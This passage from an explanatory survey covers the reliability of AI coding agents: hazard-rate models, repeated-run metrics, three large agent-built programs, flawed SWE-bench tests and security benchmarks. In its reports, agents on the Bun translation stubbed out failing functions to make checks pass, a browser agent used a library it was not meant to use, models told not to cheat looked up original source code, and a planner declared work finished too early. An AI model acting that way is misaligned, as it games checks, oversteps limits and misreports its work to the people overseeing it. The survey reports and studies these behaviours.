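Higher reliability would also take longer to reach. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, agents would go from completing half of 40-hour tasks to completing 99% of them in about 22 months on the constant-hazard curve, or 30 months on the log-logistic curve. Each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would add 12 or 15 months respectively. Ord used the older doubling time of seven months and estimated a delay of four years for 99%, plus two years for each further nine.

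### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task affects when a manager should check on an agent. If it falls, the manager could watch the first hour and then leave the agent alone. If it rises, the later work needs more attention, and shorter tasks would be safer.

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of constant hazard with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of survival times:

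S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s sets how long tasks can be, and the shape k sets how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. In fits to METR's data, k was below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for most leading models. It was about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. Hamilton took this as a sign that the hazard falls as a task goes on, and falls faster for people, perhaps because they are better at correcting mistakes. Newer models had a lower failure rate overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

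Because of this, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Long tasks now look more feasible than before, but very high reliability on short tasks looks less feasible. With k at 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time drops to about two minutes, and the length it can complete 99.9% of the time drops to under three seconds.

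But it was unclear from METR's data whether the Weibull curve was the right one. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted seven models better and the log-logistic curve fitted another seven better. The two curves are nearly the same at moderate success rates, and telling them apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take well over 10,000 easy tasks. Ord noted that when both curves are fitted to the same records, the 99% horizon from the Weibull is a twentieth of the log-logistic value. He concluded that such horizons are very uncertain.

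A more basic objection is that a horizon curve compares different tasks rather than following one task from start to finish. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent and half are easy. Its hazard is constant within each task, with a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and 16 hours on easy ones.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
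| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |

The agent's hourly risk of failure is constant within each task, but the average risk implied by the last column falls from 27% in the first hour to about 6% an hour between the fourth and the eighth. It falls because the successes at eight hours come almost entirely from easy tasks, where the risk is low. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

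Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a suitable mixture of constant hazards can exactly produce any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less. Mixtures of rising hazards can produce it too. In a model where tasks differ by a hidden difficulty, the shape k within each task can be any number at or above the slope of the overall curve. The same holds for Weibull fits, so a fitted value of 0.6 shows only that k within tasks is at least 0.6, and more data of the same kind would not determine k.

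Zhao's solution is to use repeated runs of the same task. Let Z be a task's hidden difficulty, so that one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Two independent runs both succeed with the square of that probability:

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k)

This is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long, so the comparison doesn't depend on the hidden difficulty. If the hazard is constant, two runs at a given length should both succeed as often as one run does at twice that length. In the invented example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 58% of the time on average, which is also the single-run success rate for two-hour tasks. If the hazard rises (k = 2), the matching task is only 1.4 times as long, and if it falls (k = 0.5), the matching task is four times as long.

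The factor for GPT-5 on METR's first set of tasks is about 1.2, with a 95% interval from 1.09 to 1.45. All five leading models in that data had intervals entirely below 2, which points to a rising hazard. An interval entirely above 2 would be clear evidence of a falling hazard, but no model in either of METR's two data releases had one.

This evidence is weaker than the proof. On the larger set of tasks, Zhao could make the most careful comparison for only five leading models, and three had intervals below 2. When the analysis used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models gave a clear result. The method also relies on several assumptions:

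- Runs of the same task are independent. If a server fault ruins two runs, they agree for the wrong reason and the hazard seems to rise. To limit this, the careful comparison pairs only runs from batches started at different times.
- The spread of hidden difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.
- The overall success curve is log-logistic.
- A long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer. METR's data can't test this, because no task appears in it at two lengths.

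If the last assumption is wrong, the result may mean only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao's paper is also a single-author preprint. Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, and reports personally checking the proofs and results.

The invented example is enough to show that horizon curves can't reveal a falling hazard. Agents may face a rising hazard, but this is unproven. Zhao proposes testing the same task at several lengths and planting errors along the way, much as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals. Until someone does this with real software work, a manager can't conclude from METR's data that an agent is less likely to fail after a successful first hour.

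### Succeeding every time

Repeated runs also measure something that matters in its own right, which is whether an agent that succeeded today would succeed tomorrow. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

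pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With nine successes in ten attempts, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 80%.

Two agents that each succeed in 90% of attempts can differ greatly in reliability. If the first has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task, its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight runs (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or 43%. If the second always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^8 is 90%. Retrying failed tasks would greatly improve the first agent's results but wouldn't change the second's.

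If the invoice firm gives either agent eight different bugs chosen at random, the agent has a 43% chance of fixing all eight. The second agent is still easier to manage because the firm can learn which kinds of work not to give it, whereas the first may fail at any job on any day.

Yao and colleagues tested agents on simulated customer service, where a language model played the customer and a program compared the final state of a database with the correct one. GPT-4o, the best model they tried, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was only about 25%. That is between the 2% expected if every task had the same 61% chance of success and the 61% expected if GPT-4o always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest.

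Results on METR's tasks, which are mostly technical, look closer to all or nothing. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao also cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría that the ordinary horizon is about 2.4 times as long as the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. For a 40-hour horizon, that task length would be roughly 17 hours.

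### Whether reliability lags behind capability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that average success has improved much faster than reliability. They borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and define twelve measures.

| Dimension | What the measures compare or count |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Across repeated runs: outcomes, the mix of actions, their order, and the resources used |
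| Robustness | Success with and without tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | How well stated confidence matches the success rate, how well it separates successes from failures, and a score combining the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. Over that period of releases, the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

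The separate measures improved unevenly. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their real success rate. Most models handled tool faults well, but many still did worse when someone reworded the request. Outcomes still varied between runs, and on GAIA some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures.

The apparent size of the gap depends on how Rabanser and colleagues built the score. They calculate the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that improves from always failing to succeeding half the time therefore drops from a full score of 1 to 0. Across a benchmark, an agent that always solves a tenth of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one with a 90% chance of solving each task scores 0.64. Yet the second agent would succeed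 five times out of five on 59% of the tasks, compared with 10% for the first.

Outcome consistency makes up a ninth of the overall score. Another two-ninths depends on how similar an agent's actions and resource use are from run to run, which may not matter to a firm that only wants a correct patch. Two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum for most models. Safety, which did improve, is left out of the overall score because averaging could hide rare disasters. The overall score could therefore stay flat even if agents became more dependable.

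Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that never fails is reliable, but rightly point out that two imperfect models with the same average score can behave very differently, as the two 90% agents do. Their results may not carry over to programming, because neither benchmark tests coding and they used only one scaffold for each.

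METR's data allow a rough test of whether reliability has lagged on technical tasks, since the 80% horizon would then have grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. Ord noted that in the original study they grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 213 and 212 days respectively. The slopes that Zhao fitted to the larger set of tasks suggest that this may have changed. By those slopes, the 80% horizon is 4.0 to 5.7 times shorter than the 50% horizon for seven leading models with 50% horizons of up to 5.6 hours, and 7.4 to 9.8 times shorter for the three with longer horizons. Between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from 5.6 to 11 hours, while the 80% horizon stayed at about 68 minutes. GPT-5.2 did better, with an 80% horizon of a little over two hours.

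These slopes are uncertain, because METR had few tasks that the newest models usually failed, and Zhao gives no margins of error. If they are right, the lag in coding comes more from particular tasks than from luck. Repeated runs of a task mostly give the same result, so a low success rate on short tasks suggests that the agent fails some of them nearly every time. With the slope fitted for Claude Opus 4.6, about 0.61, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 74 seconds, instead of eight minutes.

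## Whole programs written with little supervision (2026)

In the first half of 2026, three engineers each ran many agents at once to produce a program of 100,000 lines or more. Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic had them write a C compiler, and Wilson Lin at Cursor had them write a web browser. Jarred Sumner had them translate Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers a year, or about 6,000 hours. On the curves fitted to METR's data, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would have about a 2% chance of completing a single task of that length if the curve is log-logistic with a slope of 0.8, and practically no chance if the hazard is constant.

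Those curves describe one agent's attempt at one task. In these projects a mistake rarely ended the work, because another agent could find and fix it. That only works if somebody has already defined correct behaviour in a form that a computer can check, and the three projects differed greatly in how much of their behaviour was defined this way. All three engineers work for companies that sell coding agents (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025), so checks by outsiders matter more.

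### A C compiler with GCC as a reference

Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler was meant to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library.

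Each agent ran in an endless loop that started a new session, with an empty context and the same prompt, whenever the last one ended. An agent therefore had to learn the state of the project from files in the shared repository. Carlini told the agents to keep progress notes there, and agents stuck on a bug often added a list of failed approaches. To claim a task, an agent saved a small text file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the program that manages the shared repository, forced the later one to choose something else. No agent was in charge, but Carlini gave some of them standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or maintaining the documentation.

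The agents began with existing compiler test suites, and each could work on a different failing test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. This division of labour failed on the Linux kernel because compiling it is one large job. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the failure came from the files in that selection. If one of 64 selected files causes the failure, recompiling half of them with GCC shows which half contains it, and repeating this finds the file in six rounds. This let different agents work on different bugs. Some files failed only in combination with another file, and finding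 those pairs took further tests.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has about 100,000 lines, builds a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It is not a replacement for GCC. Even with every optimisation on, its code is less efficient than GCC's with none. One stage of starting Linux on x86 processors still depends on GCC, because the new compiler's output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32.

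Late in the project, new features often broke parts that had worked. Carlini added continuous integration, which runs the tests on every change, and stricter rules against breaking existing code. He also tried hard to fix several of the remaining limitations himself but only partly succeeded, and he concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback agents got from them. He watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He shortened the test output to a few lines to save context, and let each agent run a fixed sample of 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours running them all. He also made some of the design decisions. The agents worked through successive sessions without help, but Carlini closely supervised the project as a whole.

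Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner argued that agents automate implementation, which makes design and long-term care of the code more important. Carlini himself rates the code as reasonable but nowhere near an expert's.

### A browser written from published standards

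In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin reported that hundreds of agents, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had written over a million lines of a web browser in close to a week. He wanted to learn how to coordinate so many agents and never intended the browser for ordinary use.

The agents had less to check their work against than Carlini's did. Lin said in an interview (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*) that the repository contained the published web standards, which the agents cited in their code. They also compared screenshots of their pages with reference images, and the Rust compiler rejected code with some kinds of error. But a standard describes behaviour in prose, so an agent can misread a rule and write code that follows the misreading.

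Lin also stopped requiring correct code at every step, because one typo could hold up hundreds of agents, many of which would try to fix the same fault. Instead, he let agents save changes with small errors for others to repair. In a later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin says that the error rate stayed small and steady, but that such a project probably needs a separate, cleaned-up copy before each release.

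Cursor's announcement linked to the code but not to a version known to work. Two days later, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the program would not compile. One attempt produced 34 errors, and none of the last 100 saved versions that the blogger tried compiled cleanly. Lin's policy could explain this, because a single error stops a Rust program from compiling. Without a working version, readers could not confirm the result from the published code.

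After Cursor added build instructions, Willison built the browser and found its pages legible, with some display faults, as he describes in a note also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. In Lin's own demonstration, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow to appear. JavaScript was off because the agents had disabled their unfinished JavaScript engine. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, had written that the browser "kind of works" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*), which seems about right.

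The claim that the agents built it from scratch needs more qualification, because they used existing libraries for jobs such as page layout. One agent added an outside JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for the agents who were writing their own. Lin blamed his instructions, which had not specified what the agents had to write themselves. In a later run, the agents had a list of libraries they must not use.

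People could stop a run but not redirect it, though they rewrote the instructions between runs. Agents told only to implement the standards spent time on features that few websites use. They also missed memory leaks and deadlocks (parts of a program waiting for each other forever) that a person would have noticed, so Lin's team added tools to limit the resources a process could use. The first version's design could not be extended into a full browser, which Lin again blamed on the instructions. A later run reorganised the whole program. This badly broke the code, but the agents had it working again within days.

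The number of lines is a poor measure of what the agents achieved. A developer quoted in Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* called the engine bloated because the browser projects Ladybird and Servo do much more with about a million lines each. Willison describes an engineer who directed a single agent to build a solid basic renderer, the part of a browser that displays pages, in three days and 20,000 lines. This renderer and the larger engine don't have the same features, but the smaller project suggests that a basic renderer doesn't require hundreds of agents.

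### Bun's translation from Zig to Rust

Bun was written in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory explicitly. Mistakes cause leaks, where memory is never released, or crashes, where the program uses memory it has already released. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. Sumner kept the original structure so that people who knew the old code would understand the new.

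Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, and Claude saved the result as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of stored data had to remain valid and recorded this in a table. Later agents, which started with empty contexts, read both files. Sumner tried the process on three source files before translating all 1,448.

He ran about 50 workflows, each a loop with fixed steps. In most of them, one agent made a change, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed memory to a library that would close it later, but Rust would have released that memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and released it a second time. The code compiled, but a reviewer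 spotted the fault.

The agents translated all the code before any of it could run. They then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, got simple commands working and started on the test suite. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they worked on the Rust version too. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests containing about 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

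The agents also satisfied checks without doing the work. When Sumner told them to get every part to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

After 11 days and at a cost of about $165,000, all tests passed on all six platforms. Sumner had monitored the workflows and read a lot of the Rust beside the original Zig. Before merging the code, he checked that the tests were really running and tried some commands himself. But reading all one million added lines in 11 days would have required reading about 3,800 lines an hour, day and night, so people can't have read most of the code before the merge.

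By July, Bun's developers had fixed all 19 regressions they knew of, things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Every line had gone through two reviewing agents and the full test suite, which missed these faults. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, a statement that checks an assumption, but the Rust equivalent that the agents chose is left out of release versions. One assertion contained a step needed to update web pages during development, so that step worked in test builds but was missing from the released program.

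The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. In a test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Part of this drop came from work done after the translation, including better tools for finding leaks. The team also began feeding unusual inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock, which had led to about 15 proposed fixes by July. Agents write these fixes and people review them.

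When the new code was merged on 14 May, Sumner was confident enough to commit to it but not yet to release it as a numbered version. Anthropic began using it in its own product, Claude Code, on 17 June. Willison found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. This confirms that people are using the translated code but does not show that it is free of faults.

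### Keeping parallel agents out of each other's way

Lin's first design, like Carlini's, had agents of equal rank that used locks to claim work, but it failed with 20 agents. All of them had to lock the same shared file before updating it. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and the group slowed to the speed of two or three agents. Carlini's agents created a separate file for each task, so claiming one task didn't block other agents from working on the rest. This difference probably explains why Carlini's design worked with 16 agents.

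Removing the lock reduced waiting, but with no agent responsible for the whole browser, agents chose small, safe changes and left the difficult parts alone. Lin then tried putting a single agent in charge of planning, assigning tasks, checking on other agents and combining their work. That agent had too many jobs, and sometimes stopped assigning work or declared the project finished too early.

The design that lasted arranged the agents in a tree. The planner at the top divides the project and can create further planners for parts of it, but planners write no code. Each worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the repository and reports to the planner that requested the work, including any concerns or departures from the plan. Lin had also used an agent to check and combine all changes, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. At its peak of about 2,000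 agents, the system divided the work well enough that most changes did not conflict.

Sumner's workflows left agents fewer choices by assigning them files or errors to work on, so they did not have to negotiate. But up to 64 agents shared four copies of the repository, and one agent's git commands could hide or delete another's unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. He found that instructions weren't enough to stop tests from using up memory or creating thousands of processes, so he had the operating system enforce limits.

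These methods mostly prevent agents from editing the same lines, but two changes can conflict even when they are in different files. For example, one agent might change the invoice firm's date helper to read the day first, while another writes a new bank import that relies on the old order. Git would merge both changes without a warning. Fu and colleagues list this kind of conflict among the open problems for groups of coding agents.

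### How much came from existing tests and programs

| | C compiler | Browser | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 (pre-release) |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at peak | About 64 |
| Time | Two weeks | About a week for the longest run | 11 days |
| Reported cost | Just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens, no price | About $165,000 |
| What defined correct behaviour | Test suites, real programs and GCC | Written standards and reference images | The old code and its test suite |
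| Outcome | Compiles Linux but can't replace GCC | Displays pages, without JavaScript | In use inside Claude Code |

The results were more useful when existing tests and programs defined the right behaviour more completely, but three cases are too few to establish that this was the cause. Bun had the newest model and an engineer who meant to ship the result, whereas the browser was an experiment. The browser was also expensive. At the average price of Bun's translation, about $2.10 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would cost $2.1 million, although prices vary between models.

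Comparisons within a company or project are better evidence. Carlini's agents, using the same model throughout, were stuck on the Linux kernel until he gave them GCC as a reference. Lin's agents at Cursor also spent over three weeks moving the company's own product from one user-interface library to another. The result passed Cursor's existing tests, although Lin said it still needed careful review. It was better than the browser code, which often did not compile.

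A good reference was not enough by itself. Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 still could not meet Linux's 32-kilobyte limit, even though that limit was a precise target.

Mistakes in a reference program also carry over into the translation. Bun's Zig code contained an error that could make it write just past the end of a list. The agents copied the error, and it began to cause crashes when they also made a related storage limit too small. If the invoice firm had its program translated this way, a perfect translation would still read 03/04 as 4 March. The method suits work that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, but fixing the firm's bug requires changing it.

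### Rebuilding programs under test conditions

Two benchmarks offer a partial check on the builders' accounts. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, an agent must rebuild one of 25 programs without seeing the source code. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets the same task for 200 programs. In both, the agent has no internet access but can read the documentation and run the original program. It can therefore find the correct output for any input, much as Carlini's agents could by consulting GCC.

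Both benchmarks tested Claude Opus 4.7, with very different results.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None |
| Limit per attempt | 10 billion tokens and 7 days on the current leaderboard | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Needed to pass | Every test | Every test |
| Programs rebuilt by Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

The MirrorCode score comes from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026). On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests for only six of the 200 programs (3%), and no other model did better.

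Part of the difference must come from the programs. ProgramBench includes some very large ones, such as the video tool FFmpeg, and every model did badly on those. The limit on steps probably matters less than it seems, since Opus 4.7 used an average of 93 steps out of 1,000 and spent $3.81. It usually stopped early, though it could have kept comparing its program with the original. In MirrorCode, an agent can run the visible tests at any time and see which ones still fail. This feedback may help explain why agents there keep working for so long, but neither benchmark varied the feedback alone.

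Most of the benchmark programs are public, so their source code was probably in the models' training data. The same is true of C compilers, so the lack of internet access in Carlini's project is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt some programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did, so memorisation can't fully explain the results.

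The ban on internet access still matters. When Yang and colleagues lifted it but told the models not to cheat, language-model reviewers flagged cheating by three of the four tested models on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly looking up the original source code. The reviewers often disagreed, so the true rate is uncertain.

Epoch AI's best-documented success is Opus 4.7's rebuild of gotree, a toolkit for biologists that has about 16,000 lines of code. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251, and Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure under the benchmark's rule. One larger task ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed on the most complex programs.

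Gotree is about a sixth the size of Carlini's compiler and a thirty-third the size of Bun's Zig code, so it makes the builders' claims more believable but doesn't confirm them at full scale. All three builders also relied on a person to notice what the agents kept getting wrong and improve the tests, workflows or instructions, and the benchmarks exclude that help.

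## What passing tests does not show (2025 and 2026)

The Rust version of Bun passed its whole test suite and still had at least 19 new faults. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones, so a suite checks only a sample of the program's behaviour. A patch that breaks the invoice firm's bank import passes the firm's suite because no test covers the import. A correct patch can also fail. If a programmer gives the date helper a setting called `date_order` and writes a test that uses that name, an agent's patch that solves the problem just as well with a setting called `day_first` will fail the test.

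The share of patches that pass is:

c(1 − r) + (1 − c)f

Here c is the share of patches that are correct, r is the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and f is the false acceptance rate. If c is 60%, r is 10% and f is 15%, the pass rate is 54% plus 6%, or 60%. This equals the true share of correct patches because the two kinds of error cancel out. But a tenth of the passing patches are wrong, and a firm that merges every passing patch would merge those too.

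### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified was meant to contain only fair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three to each problem, and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

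They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail the description didn't mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had requested. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

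The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated. If no honest attempt could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, which the best models had nearly reached.

Models do pass some of these problems, possibly because they have memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django, a web framework, had added the parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce fixes or details of problem descriptions from memory.

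Auditing only the problems a model fails will mostly uncover tests that are too strict. If the tests are too weak to reject a wrong patch, the model appears to have solved the problem, so the audit leaves it out.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After agents investigated them, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken (27.4% of all tasks), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all tasks were broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

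This time OpenAI also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged such tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. Weak tests could account for some of these passes. The model may also have guessed an unstated requirement or already known the answer, or the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

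A small lead near the top of either benchmark is therefore poor evidence that one model programs better than another. Comparisons between two ways of using the same model are safer, because the faulty tests and whatever the model memorized are the same in both cases. One example is the 15-point gain that Mohsin and colleagues obtained from their search procedure.

### What maintainers would merge

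Maintainers look for more than correct behaviour when they decide whether to merge a patch. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand and found none ready to merge.

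Four of the 15 patches had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, two had other quality problems, and one didn't implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

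That sample was very small, and METR's staff did the reviewing. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. In the main analysis, they reviewed only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and they ignored any lack of new tests.

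The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. Some rejections therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between reviewers. METR allowed for this by dividing the models' merge rates by 0.68. For example, an agent with a 60% test pass rate and a 20% merge rate would have an adjusted merge rate of 20% ÷ 0.68, or about 29%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. The benchmark's scores were 24 points higher than the adjusted merge rates on average, and 35 points higher than the unadjusted ones. On these issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench has too few long tasks to estimate a time horizon precisely.

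The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the reported problem. Patches rejected for the last two reasons are false acceptances by the tests, and they would hurt a firm's customers immediately. Poor code quality matters less to a firm whose staff never read the code, at least until an agent has to change it.

In METR's study, maintainers saw patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only 1 of them. This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit because an overly strict test does harm only when someone submits a correct patch. OpenAI examined problems that a strong model kept failing, whereas METR drew its small, non-random sample from all the failed patches, many of which were probably incorrect.

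METR doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. This makes the comparison with people unfair, but the setup resembles unsupervised code generation, where no reviewer comments either. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current agents may do better. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

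### Working code that an attacker can exploit

Ordinary tests use the inputs a program is supposed to receive, but an attacker sends others. Some recent benchmarks therefore run two hidden sets of tests, one to check that the program works and one to attack it. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 186 tasks from features that human programmers had first written with a vulnerability. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and resisted the attacks.

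Models released in 2026 write working code more often, but on tasks of this kind most of it is still vulnerable. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages. The agent had to fill in a function, write a whole file or rebuild part of a repository, and the instructions never mentioned security. Six models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

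One task was to rebuild a file that imports an archive of settings. The agent using Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, and through them found and fixed a bug in how its code handled corrupt archives. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. The agent had used the default mode of a parsing library, which lets an uploaded file specify what kinds of object the program creates. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe mode and passed every test.

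The agents did best at avoiding memory errors, with 34% of attempts both working and secure. The defence against these errors is usually a local check, such as whether an index lies inside a list. The agents almost never prevented a program from disclosing information it should withhold (0.7%), because that depends on a policy the instructions don't state, such as which employees may see a customer's bank details.

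When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with little loss of function. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only about one percentage point. Firms should include such a sentence in every request, but even with it no model reached 50%.

These percentages don't measure how often everyday code fails, because every task comes from a place where programmers had already made an exploitable mistake, and Wu and colleagues preferred difficult cases. Several of them work on Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model was among those tested and also helped write the tests and instructions. The model ranked in the middle, so there is no sign that this helped it.

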